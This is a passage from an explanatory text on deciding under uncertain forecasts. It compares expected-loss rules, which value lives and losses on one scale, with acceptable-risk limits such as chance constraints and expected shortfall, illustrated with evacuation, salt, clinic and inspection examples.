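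The same utility function lowers the threshold for protecting against a large loss. Suppose a household with 100,000 euros could lose 96,000 in a flood, and could prevent the loss by spending 19,000 on barriers. The cost-loss ratio in money is 19/96, or 19.8%. With wealth measured in thousands of euros, the household's utility is √100 = 10 if it does nothing and no flood comes, √81 = 9 if it buys the barriers, and √4 = 2 if the flood comes and it has no barriers. Buying the barriers lowers its utility by 1 and prevents a drop of 8, so the threshold is 1/8, or 12.5%.

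If the forecast chance of a flood is 15%, the expected damage is 14,400 euros, which is less than the 19,000 euros the barriers cost. A household that minimised expected money losses would not buy them. The risk-averse household would, because its expected utility is 9 with the barriers and 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 2 = 8.8 without them.

The effect depends on how large the loss is compared with the household's wealth. If the flood threatened 960 euros and protection cost 190 euros, the same household's threshold would be 19.8%, to one decimal place, whether it measured losses in money or in utility. A town with a large budget and many modest decisions can therefore measure losses in money with little error. A market trader with 100 euros at stake can do the same, but a trader whose whole livelihood is in the stall would need to use utility.

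### Putting lives and money on one scale

Economists usually put deaths on a money scale through the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would pay an average of $1,000 each to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death or what a particular person is worth.

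Researchers can derive such a value for a specific danger, as Barbieri, Mazzanti and colleagues (2022) did for earthquakes in *Risk Attitudes to Catastrophic Events*, using a survey of a representative sample of Italians. Willingness to pay can also measure the cost of protection, including costs beyond direct expenses such as petrol and hotel bills. Gellman and colleagues (2024) used it to estimate that hurricane evacuations in the United States cost from $11 million to more than $120 million per storm.

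When a decision has many kinds of loss, analysts can use multi-attribute utility, a method that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book. The decision-maker scores each kind of loss separately, gives each a weight, and adds up the weighted scores. Suppose a town is deciding whether to evacuate a riverside district, and gives 100 points to the worst combination of the three losses it cares about:

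| Loss | Worst case | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 1 million euros | 20 |
| Disruption | 10,000 person-days | 10 |
| Injuries | 20 people | 70 |

If the town evacuates, it loses 500,000 euros and 8,000 person-days, or 10 + 8 = 18 points. If people stay and the river floods, the town loses 5,000 person-days and 20 people are injured, or 5 + 70 = 75 points. If they stay and there is no flood, the town loses nothing. The town should evacuate when the chance of a flood is above 18/75, or 24%.

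One million euros is worth 20 points and one injury is worth 3.5, so the town is treating an injury as equal to 175,000 euros. Officials may find it easier to compare whole ranges ("20 injuries or a million euros?") than to name that price directly, but they still set it when they make the comparison. Adding the points also assumes that an injury is just as bad whether or not the evacuation has used up the town's money.

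### An evacuation, and the L'Aquila earthquake

Suppose moving one person out of a threatened area costs $500. If the person stays and the disaster comes, the chance of death is 1%. With a life valued at $10 million, staying through the disaster has an expected loss of 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000. The threshold is

$$\frac{C}{L} = \frac{500}{0.01 \times 10{,}000{,}000} = 0.5\%.$$

The authority should evacuate when the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 200. The number of people makes no difference as long as they all face the same cost and danger, because the total cost and the expected loss grow in proportion. Baron makes the more general point that when everyone faces the same outcomes and values them alike, the best choice for one person is also best for the group.

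As with the bridge closures, nearly all evacuations near this threshold would be false alarms. But the forecast probability of an earthquake rarely gets this high.

A magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila, in central Italy, on 6 April 2009, after three months of smaller shocks. Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, asked whether the forecast probabilities would have justified an evacuation. They combined the chance of strong shaking with estimates of the resulting losses, and compared the result with the cost of moving people. They concluded that evacuation "is rarely cost-effective" and that future measures should concentrate on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

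The main reason is that the probability was so low. Just before the earthquake struck, the standard forecasting models put the chance of one this large in the next day at between 0.005% and 0.01%. *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values* (Gulia, Tormann and colleagues, 2016) repeated the analysis with newer models of shaking and casualties. It valued a life at $1 million and tried evacuation costs of $20, $50 and $500 per person per day.

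Their $50 and $1 million have the same ratio as the $500 and $10 million in the invented example, so in both cases leaving is worth the cost only if the person's own chance of dying is above 1 in 20,000. If the chance of an earthquake is 0.01%, an earthquake would have to kill half of those who stay to reach that level. At the invented death rate of 1%, the threshold for the chance of an earthquake is 0.5%, or 50 times the forecast. Evacuating only very weak buildings, with a death rate of, say, 10%, would lower the threshold to 0.05%, still five times the forecast.

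Gulia and colleagues then tried a forecast that also accounted for the rise in the proportion of larger shocks over the preceding days. It reached 0.45%, about 50 times the standard forecast. Three days before the earthquake, the risk to people in dry-stone and adobe houses had already passed the $50 threshold, so the same method of weighing losses supported evacuating the weakest buildings. But the researchers knew when the earthquake had happened, and they say the method needs testing on many other sequences, including those that did not end in a large earthquake.

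The value assigned to a life can affect an evacuation decision as much as the forecast does. Wild and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, calculated thresholds for evacuating parts of Auckland, a city built on a volcanic field. For a three-month evacuation, the threshold was 0.83% if a life was valued at NZ$4.46 million, a value of a statistical life, and 2.05% if it was valued at NZ$1.8 million, 25 times the average annual income per person. If the forecast chance of volcanic impact were 1.5%, evacuation would be justified at the first value but not at the second, though both are defensible.

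### When people do not know their losses

Raftery's main objection to the expected-loss rule was that people are often unaware of their loss functions. Surveys give this some support, since people's answers can be inconsistent. In experiments that Johnson describes, people would pay $14.12 on average for $100,000 of life insurance covering terrorism on a flight to London, but only $12.13 for the same insurance covering death from any cause. He attributes the difference to how easily people can imagine a terrorist attack, which makes it seem more likely than it is. A value of life inferred from such payments would depend on how the question was worded.

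A user choosing between two actions, as with the salt order, needs only a ratio, not a whole loss function. Douglas and Azarbakht (2020), in *Cost–benefit analyses to assess the potential of Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, used only the ratio of avoidable loss to cost. They left out damage to buildings when considering evacuation, because moving people does not prevent it. They report figures that the risk analyst Gordon Woo proposed for northern Italy after the 2012 earthquakes there. Restocking emergency supplies would cost 1,000 euros and could avoid a loss of 500,000, so it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.2%. Removing the stocks from a petrochemical complex would cost 20,000 euros and could avoid a loss of 20 million, so the threshold would be 0.1%.

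If even the ratio is uncertain, the user can try a range of values, as the town could with its loss from a miss. Douglas and Azarbakht drew 96 maps of Europe for different combinations of ratio and other assumptions. They found that actions costing less than 1% of the loss they avoid would be worthwhile in the more earthquake-prone parts of the Mediterranean region. In northern Europe, actions would be worthwhile only if they were extremely cheap or the risk rose enormously.

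Woo (2017), in *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, estimates that the ratio of loss to cost could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. For the invented evacuation, the threshold could then be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%. The standard L'Aquila forecast of 0.01% is below this range, so the decision not to evacuate would hold for any threshold in it. The later forecast of 0.45% is inside the range, so the decision depends on the ratio. In such cases, Woo proposes advising an action according to how confident analysts are that its benefits exceed its costs.

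### When people refuse to price lives

Some people could put a price on a life but think it wrong to do so. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for a choice between money and something people hold sacred, such as a life. In his experiments, people responded with moral outrage, even towards somebody who only considered making the trade. An official who publishes a value of life in an evacuation plan may therefore lose public trust, even if the plan is sensible.

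Woo replies that a free public hospital already limits what it will pay to save a life whenever it refuses a patient a drug because of its cost. He sees no contradiction between accepting such limits and believing that every life is beyond price. Individuals accept limits too. Stefánsson observes that the many people who say they would never risk their lives for a chance of winning £10 would still cross a road to pick up a £10 note. If a life counted infinitely more than money, an authority would have to evacuate whenever the forecast probability was above zero, and nobody could justify driving to work.

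This reply shows that the price must be finite, but it doesn't determine what it is. Someone may be unable to decide between a price of $2 million and one of $10 million. Philosophers can represent this indecision with a set of utility functions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common rule for such sets: reject an option only if another is at least as good under every function and better under at least one.

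In the evacuation example, valuing a life at $2 million gives a threshold of 2.5%, and valuing it at $10 million gives 0.5%. Values in between give thresholds in between. The authority should therefore evacuate at a probability of 3% and not evacuate at 0.3%. At 1% the rule allows either decision, so the authority would need another way to choose, but it would not have to invent a preference.

### When people disagree

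Disagreement between people is harder to deal with than uncertainty, because the utility theorem gives each person a scale but no way to compare one person's scale with another's. Two people can give identical answers about every gamble even if one finds the worst outcome unbearable and the other finds it merely unpleasant. Adding their utilities, as Baron does for whole populations, requires the further assumption that the units are comparable.

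People also differ in how much they would pay to avoid a risk. Woo contrasts a mother of young children, who would pay for a ride home in a lightning storm, with a youth who is happy to walk. Each can act on their own threshold, but a city can't close a bridge for only some drivers. A value of a statistical life averages over such differences. The International Whaling Commission's members could not agree on how serious different errors in setting a quota would be relative to each other, and the commission used a different kind of rule.

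A group can sometimes agree on an action without agreeing on the losses. If the members' thresholds run from 0.5% to 2.5%, all of them will support evacuating at 3%. At 1% they will disagree and need a vote, a negotiation or an official with the authority to decide.

### The case that every evaluation assumes an objective

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2025) argues in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* that any judgement that a decision was good or bad assumes some objective, whether or not the person judging states it, so going without a loss function does not avoid the problem. An auditor who criticises the town for three needless wind warnings without asking how many storms it missed is in effect giving misses no weight. Hullman's own example is research on how well people decide with help from AI, where many papers draw conclusions about decision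 quality without defining what the participants were supposed to optimise. She says that if a correct answer truly cannot be defined, nobody should evaluate the decisions at all.

Like the earthquake researchers, she deals with the lack of an agreed loss function by trying a class of functions or a few plausible ones. She replies to the complaint that people don't behave as the theory says by explaining that it is a standard for comparison, not a description of behaviour. The Allais choices are harder for her to answer, because many people who make them stand by their choices after hearing the argument against them.

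One reader of Hullman's post worried instead that handing the decision to a calculation could weaken the responsibility officials should feel when they impose losses on some people for the benefit of others. Hullman agreed that accountability is a common reason for not automating decisions, but thought it would sometimes conflict with reducing harm across a whole population.

Her argument supports stating an objective, but the expected-loss rule requires more than that. The town council's 5% limit on unwarned high wind is also a stated objective, and an auditor could check the town's record against it without putting a value on any loss. But choosing a limit still implies a comparison of losses. If the council warns at a 10% chance of high wind and stays silent at 4%, it is acting as if a miss were between 9 and 24 times as bad as a false alarm.

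## Deciding by an acceptable level of risk

Engineers, investors and safety regulators apply limits like the town council's to much larger decisions. Often several actions satisfy the limit, and the decision-maker then takes the cheapest or most beneficial of them. With a limit of α, the acceptable-risk rule becomes

$$\text{minimise cost}(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{bad outcome}\mid a)\le \alpha.$$

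Suppose the town that is ordering road salt wants at most a 20% chance of running short. Its forecast gives a 40% chance of needing more than 300 tonnes and a 20% chance of needing more than 400, so 300 tonnes is too little. Both 400 and 500 tonnes meet the limit, and the town orders 400 because it costs less. With a limit of 5%, it would have to order 500.

### Safety first, chance constraints and satisficing

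The economist A. D. Roy applied the idea to investors in "Safety First and the Holding of Assets" (*Econometrica*, July 1952). The investor names a level of wealth that would be a disaster, such as bankruptcy. Chiu, Wong and Li (2012), in *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, describe Roy's rule as minimising the probability of ending below that level while keeping expected wealth at or above it.

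Roy minimized the probability of disaster, while Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who worked on industrial planning, set a limit on it in advance. Their method, which they named in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), lets a plan break a requirement, such as meeting demand, as long as the probability of doing so stays within that limit. Their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) shows when a planner can replace such a condition with one that contains no probabilities. In the salt example, "at most a 20% chance of running short" becomes "order at least 400 tonnes".

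In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that people usually divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and take an option that is good enough, rather than looking for the best one. He later called this satisficing. His example is a house seller who will accept any offer of $15,000 or more. The seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but offers usually arrive one at a time, and the seller has to answer one before seeing the next. In Simon's basic version, every possible result of the chosen action has to be satisfactory, which amounts to a risk limit of zero. Charnes and Cooper related his idea to a rule that maximises the probability of a satisfactory result.

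### Why a limit is easier to use

A user who has set a limit on risk needs only one percentile of the forecast. The town that accepts at most a 5% chance of running short of salt looks up the 95th percentile of its forecast need and orders that amount. It does not have to know what a shortage costs, or put injuries and money on one scale, which many people refuse to do.

Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, report that product designers rarely maximise expected utility, because they usually lack the skills to assess a utility function. Commercial software for structural analysis has chance constraints built in, and planners have used them in energy, water supply, telecommunications and insurance. Similarly, Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, thinks it more realistic that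 poor rice growers put safety first and then compare incomes than that they calculate expected utilities.

Looking for a good option instead of the best one can also save a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game could unfold in about 10²⁴ ways. In the two positions he tried, a player who searched only for clearly winning positions could examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

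Setting a risk limit also requires choosing which hazards and what period it covers. A council that sets separate 5% limits for unwarned wind, flooding and ice accepts up to a 14% chance that at least one of them occurs without warning, if the three are independent. Bordley and Pollock distinguish between limits on each requirement and a limit on all of them jointly. The council also has to decide whether the 5% applies to a day or to a winter. If the forecast chance of high wind were 4% on each of 90 days, a daily limit would never require a warning, and the town could expect between three and four unwarned storms.

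The estimated percentile also has to be accurate. Spreen (2023), in *Risk Modeling and Stochastic Programming*, notes that such models usually treat the probability distribution as known with certainty. The 95th percentile depends on rare, extreme outcomes, for which forecasters have the fewest past cases to check.

### What a limit implies about losses

Since the expected-loss rule turns a loss ratio into a threshold, the same formula can turn a threshold into a loss ratio. Suppose somebody protects whenever the chance of an event is above 5%. That policy has the least expected loss if the cost-loss ratio, *C*/*L*, is 5%, so *L* = 20*C*. In other words, the person is acting as if an unprotected event costs 20 times as much as protection. The extra loss from a miss, *L* − *C*, is then 19 times the extra loss from a false alarm, *C*. For any threshold *p*,

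$$\frac{L}{C}=\frac{1}{p},\qquad \frac{\text{extra loss from a miss}}{\text{extra loss from a false alarm}}=\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

| Threshold for acting | Loss prevented, relative to cost of protection | Miss relative to false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 99 |
| 5% | 20 | 19 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 20% | 5 | 4 |

The right-hand column is the implied loss ratio, which is the ratio somebody would have to believe in for the limit to be the best policy. The decision-maker may not believe in it. The council may have picked 5% only because it is a familiar number, and Bordley and Pollock say that engineers commonly take their limits from earlier projects that went well.

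For the town, a needless warning has an extra loss of 20,000 euros, so the 5% limit implies that a miss has an extra loss of 380,000. In the loss table it is only 80,000. The limit is reasonable if an unannounced storm does another 300,000 euros of harm that the table leaves out, such as injuries or a loss of trust. Otherwise, it is too strict.

The same method works for amounts. Suppose a planner acts on the 5% quantile of a forecast, as a cautious fishery or power supply manager might. The true value will be lower than the planner assumed in 5% of cases. If losses grow in proportion to the error, the 5% quantile is the best choice when each unit of overestimate is 19 times as bad as each unit of underestimate, because 1/(1 + 19) is 5%.

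A single choice implies only a range of cost ratios. When the town orders 500 tonnes of salt instead of 400, it pays for 100 extra tonnes that it has only a 20% chance of needing. That makes sense if a missing tonne costs more than four times as much as a leftover one, which here means more than 120 euros. Emergency salt costs only 90 euros extra, so the larger order is justified only if a shortage also causes other losses, such as accidents on icy roads.

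Using the same probability limit in different situations can imply different values for the same harm. Suppose an authority evacuates whenever the chance of a disaster is above 5%. On a flood plain, moving a person costs $500, and someone who stays through a flood has a 1% chance of dying. The 5% limit then implies a loss of $500/0.05 = $10,000 for each person who stays through a flood, and so a value of $1 million for a life. Near a chemical works, moving a person costs $50, and someone who stays through a leak has a 10% chance of dying. The implied loss is $1,000, and the implied value of a life is $10,000. An authority that considered $1 million correct in both places should evacuate around the chemical works when the chance of a leak is above 0.05%.

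*On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* criticizes many warning systems because it is unclear whether their thresholds are optimal for any loss function. For a single yes-or-no warning, some cost-loss ratio will always justify the threshold, so the harder test is whether the people responsible would defend that ratio once they saw it.

### How bad things get beyond the limit

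A limit on the chance of running short counts a shortage of one tonne the same as a shortage of 200 tonnes. Banks face the same problem with value at risk, the loss that a portfolio has only a given probability of exceeding. A 95% value at risk of 1 million euros means the chance of losing more than 1 million is at most 5%.

Suppose two portfolios each have a 96% chance of losing nothing. In the other 4% of cases, one loses 1 million euros and the other loses 100 million. The 95% value at risk is zero for both, so a cap on value at risk would not stop a trader from taking on the larger potential loss, for instance by selling insurance against a rare event.

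Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5%. These are the 4% with a loss and another 1% without, so the expected shortfall is 0.8 million euros for one portfolio and 80 million for the other. A cap on expected shortfall is stricter than the same cap on value at risk, and it makes the optimisation easier to compute, as the course notes *Chance Constraints* point out.

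In 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5% for calculating how much capital banks need to cover trading losses. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two figures are almost equal, at about 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. When extreme losses are more common than in a normal distribution, banks need more capital under expected shortfall.

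Expected shortfall is harder to check than value at risk. An auditor can test a 99% value at risk by seeing whether losses exceeded it on about one day in a hundred. Gneiting proved in his paper on point forecasts that no scoring method can do the equivalent for expected shortfall on its own. Banks still compare their daily results with value at risk under the new standard. Expected shortfall also requires measuring the size of every extreme loss on one scale. A bank can do this easily, but a town worried about deaths would lose the main advantage of a limit, which is not having to do so.

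Sometimes the size of a failure doesn't matter much. An investor who goes bankrupt may not care by how much. Bordley and Pollock restrict their method to products for which any violation, however small, is a complete failure. But when a river overflows a dike, the depth of the flooding usually matters a lot.

Maximising the probability of success has the same weakness. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson found only "superficial attractiveness" in the rule of always choosing the option more likely to leave you better off. Under this rule, you would take a bet with a 51% chance of winning one euro and a 49% chance of losing a thousand.

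### The jump at the limit

Under either rule, a small change in the forecast, such as from 4% to 6%, can change the decision. Under the expected-loss rule, this does little harm because the two actions have almost the same expected loss near the threshold. At the council's 5% limit, however, warning has an expected loss of 22,500 euros, compared with 7,500 for not warning. When the forecast rises from 4% to 6%, the council's expected loss therefore rises from 6,000 to 23,000 euros, although the danger has hardly changed.

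With an ensemble of 51 runs, the raw chance of high wind is 3.9% if two runs produce it and 5.9% if three do, so a single run can determine whether the town closes its market.

In a sharper example from Bordley and Pollock, one design for a product meets all its safety requirements with exactly the minimum probability that the company has set, while another always meets them but costs a penny more. The acceptable-risk rule always rejects the safer design, and the engineer may never learn that it existed. Under modern product liability law, the company could be liable for an injury that a slightly more expensive design would have prevented.

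*Against the De Minimis Principle* distinguishes accepting a risk from ignoring it. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects after weighing it against the likely benefit of a medicine. Ignoring a risk means leaving it out of the weighing. A rule with a fixed limit ignores every risk below that limit. If 4% is below the limit, reducing a risk from 4% to zero isn't worth even a penny under the rule, while removing the last percentage point above the limit is worth any amount of money.

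No utility function can produce choices like these. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, explains that a fixed limit violates two conditions of the utility theorem, continuity and independence. Suppose a risky investment has a 4% chance of ruin and a high expected return, and a safe one has no chance of ruin and a lower return. With a 5% limit, the investor takes the risky one. If the investor also faces a 3% chance of ruin from an unrelated lawsuit, the total chance of ruin is 6.9% with the risky investment and 3% with the safe one, so the investor has to switch. Independence requires the investor to disregard the lawsuit, since its risk is the same with either investment.

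If ruin is equally bad whatever causes it, the investment adds slightly less risk than it did before the lawsuit, because the lawsuit may ruin the investor anyway. This weakens the defence of the switch on the grounds that a person who already faces one danger should be more careful about others.

### When a better forecast raises the cost

People who minimise expected loss can't do worse on average with a free, calibrated forecast, because they can always ignore it. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970) defines the value of perfect information as the gain a planner would expect from knowing the outcome in advance, which is the most anyone should pay for a forecast. With an acceptable-risk rule, this value can be negative.

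Suppose a clinic stocks a drug and must throw away any unused units at the end of each day. It needs one unit on 96% of days and ten units on the other 4%. Each unit costs 1, and the clinic allows at most a 5% chance of running short on any day. Without a daily forecast, the chance of needing ten units is 4% every day, so the clinic stocks one unit at a cost of 1.

Now give the clinic a perfect forecast. On the days when it needs ten units, a stock of one would leave it short for certain, so the rule requires ten. Its average cost is

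$$0.96\times 1+0.04\times 10=1.36.$$

The forecast has raised the cost by 36%. Less complete forecasts can also raise it:

| Forecast | Average cost | Days short |
|---|---|---|
| 4% every day | 1 | 4% |
| Identifies half of the ten-unit days, with no false alarms | 1.18 | 2% |
| Perfect | 1.36 | 0% |
| 8% on half of the days, 0% on the others | 5.50 | 0% |

All four forecasts are calibrated. With the last one, the clinic has to stock ten units on half of all days, because 8% is above the limit.

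The original example comes from Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974). Partial and perfect information both had negative value in it, and perfect information had the lower value, as in the first three rows of the table. Charnes and Cooper objected in 1975, in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, that Blau had only sketched his wider criticisms of their method.

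The argument went on for more than a decade. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), Hogan, Morris and Thompson judged the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and found little evidence that people applied it with the necessary care. Charnes and Cooper replied in 1983 that the example was artificial and the analysis wrong. Hogan, Morris and Thompson answered in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) that this was a side issue. In 1985, Jagannathan added a utility function to the problem, and the negative values of information disappeared. LaValle pointed out in 1987 that this had changed the problem, so Blau's example still stood. The same year, Nau used a numerical example in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* to show how hard it is to explain the value of information when the planner works with chance constraints.

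The clinic's figures support Blau, but the clinic isn't necessarily worse off, because the cost column leaves out the harm from shortages. With the perfect forecast, the clinic spends an average of 0.36 more a day and avoids shortages on 4% of days, which works out to 9 per shortage avoided. The forecast is an improvement if a shortage does more than 9 worth of harm, but if it does less, the rule makes the clinic spend too much. We can't tell which is true from the limit alone.

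The effect also disappears if the limit applies to the long-run frequency of shortages instead of to each forecast. The clinic may then be short on up to 5% of all days. Even with a perfect forecast, it can go on stocking one unit at a cost of 1 and be short on 4% of days, so the forecast can no longer raise its cost. The forecast could even reduce the cost to 0.96, because the clinic could stock nothing on the ten-unit days, when it would be short anyway. Few people would want this, since one unit would still have treated one patient. A long-run limit makes it cheapest to use the permitted shortages on the days when meeting demand would cost most.

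A long-run limit is also harder to meet when frequencies can change. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) studies users who share one forecast but have different goals and different limits on a running total, such as a fixed budget or a minimum time in operation. In the simplest version of the method, users drop any action that has ever broken one of their limits, and otherwise act as if the forecast were correct. Each user's total violation then stays below a constant, however many decisions they make.

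Their users also do nearly as well on average as if they had always taken the single action that turned out best among those that would have met the limit every time. Earlier researchers had proved that when outcomes may follow any pattern, no method can always match the best action that meets the limit only on average. The clinic could use its long-run limit safely because it knew that ten-unit days would make up 4% of the total.

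### Paying not to know

Some people can avoid the extra cost of information by not collecting it. Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, analyse an owner who must repair a structure when its probability of failure is above a legal limit. Suppose a repair costs 100 and a failure costs the owner 200 but costs society 1,000. The owner would repair only if the chance of failure were above 50%. For society, a repair is worthwhile above 10%, so the regulator sets the limit there.

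If the structure has a 9% chance of failure, the owner does nothing and has an expected loss of 18. An inspection might change the estimate to 7% or 11%, with equal chances. At 11% the owner would have to repair, so the expected loss with an inspection is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 100 = 57. This is 39 more than without the inspection, so the owner would pay up to 39 to prevent it, even if the inspection were free.

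At 11% the owner has the opposite incentive. The law requires a repair costing 100, but an inspection that might lower the estimate to 9% or raise it to 13% would cut the expected loss to 59. The owner would therefore pay up to 41 for information that moves the estimate by only two percentage points. Pozzi and colleagues prove that the size of the jump in expected loss at the limit determines how much an owner might pay to get or avoid information, and that this amount can approach the full cost of the repair when the limit is close to zero.

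They mention an environmental clean-up project as a possible real case. Its managers took few field samples, which reduced the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success. The law can have a similar effect, since it usually punishes knowingly exposing others to a risk more severely than carelessly failing to notice it.

Their remedy is to change the owner's losses. If the owner had to pay a penalty of 800 after a failure, its total loss would be 1,000, the same as society's. It would then choose to repair whenever the probability of failure was above 10%, even without a risk limit. At a probability of 9%, the inspection would reduce its expected loss from 90 to 85, so it would want the information. This works only if the regulator can estimate society's losses and the owner can afford the penalty. A company that would go bankrupt after a collapse has little reason to fear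 a larger fine.

### When the two methods agree

For a repeated choice between two actions with the same stakes each time, any limit on acceptable risk gives the same decisions as the expected-loss rule with a corresponding loss ratio. A town that always faces the same wind, market and damage can therefore use the same threshold for years, recalculating it only when something changes, such as when a festival makes a warning more expensive.

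With more than two options, the methods agree most closely when crossing the line has a fixed penalty, however far the outcome goes beyond it. Arzac, building on the work of the economist Harry Markowitz, shows that this is the only utility function for people who care about just two things, their expected wealth and their probability of ruin. Such a person chooses the option with the highest value of

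$$\text{expected wealth}-K\times P(\text{ruin}),$$

where *K* is the penalty. A lower limit on the chance of ruin corresponds to a higher penalty, but the match is not perfect. Arzac gives an example with three portfolios:

| Chance of ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|
| 35% | 0.89 |
| 55% | 0.97 |
| 75% | 1.12 |

An investor with a limit of 60% would take the middle one. No penalty *K* can justify this choice, because the middle portfolio is better than the one above it only if *K* is below 0.4, and better than the one below it only if *K* is above 0.75. Arzac advises investors to work out the best portfolio for every possible limit, discard those that no penalty would justify, and choose from the rest. He also proves that the problem does not arise when returns follow a normal distribution and average returns are above the survival level.

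Bordley and Pollock connect the methods in another way. Using a limit means assuming that the line between success and failure is known exactly, but a designer often isn't sure how cheap a product has to be for customers to buy it. The designer can estimate the probability that each price will be low enough, then maximise the probability of meeting both the price target and the safety requirements.

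Suppose customers will accept a price of 10 euros with a probability of 80%, and a price of 10.01 euros with a probability of 79.9%. The cheaper design is safe with a probability of 95%, so if safety and acceptance of the price are independent, its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%. The more expensive design is almost certainly safe, so its chance of success is about 79.9%, which makes it the better choice. Bordley and Pollock point out that any bounded utility function can be interpreted as the probability of meeting an uncertain target, so this method is expected utility in a form that engineers already know.

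### The case for limits

The expected-loss rule adds up losses across people, so a large saving for many can outweigh a serious danger to a few. Suppose reinforcing a dam would cost 10 million euros, and without the work each of the ten people in the hamlet below has a 5% chance of being killed by a dam failure. The expected number of deaths is 0.5. If each life is valued at 10 million euros, the expected loss is 5 million, which is less than the cost of the work, so under the rule the dam should not be reinforced. Many people would say that the ten have a right not to face such a danger, however much the others save, and a limit on each person's risk expresses that right directly.

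An economist could reply that the loss function should include a penalty for concentrating danger on a few people. That would give the right answer for the dam, but somebody would have to choose the penalty, probably by asking what risk to one person is too much. The stronger reply is that a strict limit on risk doesn't cap the cost of meeting it. If ten people were just above the limit, the authority would have to bring them just below it even if that cost a billion euros.

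Regulators can combine a limit on risk with a comparison of costs and benefits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for members of the public. Below that level, it still expects companies to reduce the risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The limit protects individuals, and the comparison gives companies a reason to make inexpensive safety improvements even when they already meet the limit.

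Limits also help hold officials to account. An official who has already decided what to do can adjust the many entries in a loss table until the calculation supports that decision. A limit published in advance leaves less room for this. It also binds people whose own losses differ from the public's, which is the reason Pozzi and colleagues give for such regulations. The official can still influence the forecast or fail to commission one, so a limit works better if the law also specifies when inspections are required.

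The third argument is that people with different values can agree on limits without agreeing on how to value losses. In Simon's account of group decisions, each member states a minimum they would find satisfactory. The group then looks for an option that meets every minimum, so nobody has to weigh one member's losses against another's.

Suppose the town's safety officer wants at most a 25% chance of running out of salt, and the treasurer wants at most a 35% chance of having 200 tonnes or more left over. Of the orders for 300, 400 and 500 tonnes, only 400 satisfies both, with a 20% chance of a shortage and a 30% chance of having that much left over. If the officer insisted on at most a 10% chance of running short, none of the three orders would satisfy both. Simon expected people in that position to lower their demands or look for new options. The town might, for example, pay a supplier to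 hold another 100 tonnes in reserve.

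## Tests on archived forecasts

Weather services keep their old forecasts and records of the weather that followed. Researchers can use these archives to test the expected-loss rule without waiting years for results or persuading anyone to change what they do. For each forecast over a year or so, they find the action with the smallest expected loss and use the recorded weather to calculate the loss that would have followed. They then add up the losses. The total shows how well the forecasts would have served an ideal user, who knows the loss function, trusts the probabilities and always follows the rule.

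Researchers could test an acceptable-risk rule on archived forecasts in the same way, but to add up the results they would need a loss table, which people who use such a rule want to avoid.

### Relative economic value

Most tests on archived forecasts use the cost-loss model, in which a user can pay *C* for full protection or risk losing *L*. The total saving in euros would depend on the size of the user's business, so researchers usually report the relative economic value, which is the saving from a forecast as a share of the saving from a perfect forecast.

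Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, defines it by comparing average daily expenses. Let *o* be the fraction of days on which the event happens. A user who knows only this frequency will either always protect, for *C* a day, or never protect, for an average of *oL* a day, whichever is cheaper. A user with perfect forecasts protects only before an event and pays *oC* a day on average. If acting on the actual forecasts costs *E* a day, their relative economic value is

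$$V=\frac{\min(C,\,oL)-E}{\min(C,\,oL)-oC}.$$

A value of 1 means the forecasts are as useful as perfect forecasts, and a value of 0 means they are no more useful than knowing the long-run frequency. The value is negative for a user who would do better to ignore the forecasts.

Take 1,000 days with high wind on 100 of them, and a forecaster who announces either "high wind" or "no high wind". The figures are invented:

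| | High wind | No high wind |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of high wind | 70 | 90 |
| Forecast of no high wind | 30 | 810 |

Suppose protection costs a user 20 a day and an unprotected storm costs 100. A user who acts on the forecasts protects on 160 days, for 3,200, and suffers 30 storms unprotected, for 3,000, which averages 6.2 a day over 1,000 days. Without forecasts, the user would never protect, because storms would cost an average of 10 a day and protection would cost 20. With perfect forecasts, the user would pay 2 a day. The value of the forecasts is (10 − 6.2)/(10 − 2) = 0.475, so they save a little under half of what perfect forecasts would save.

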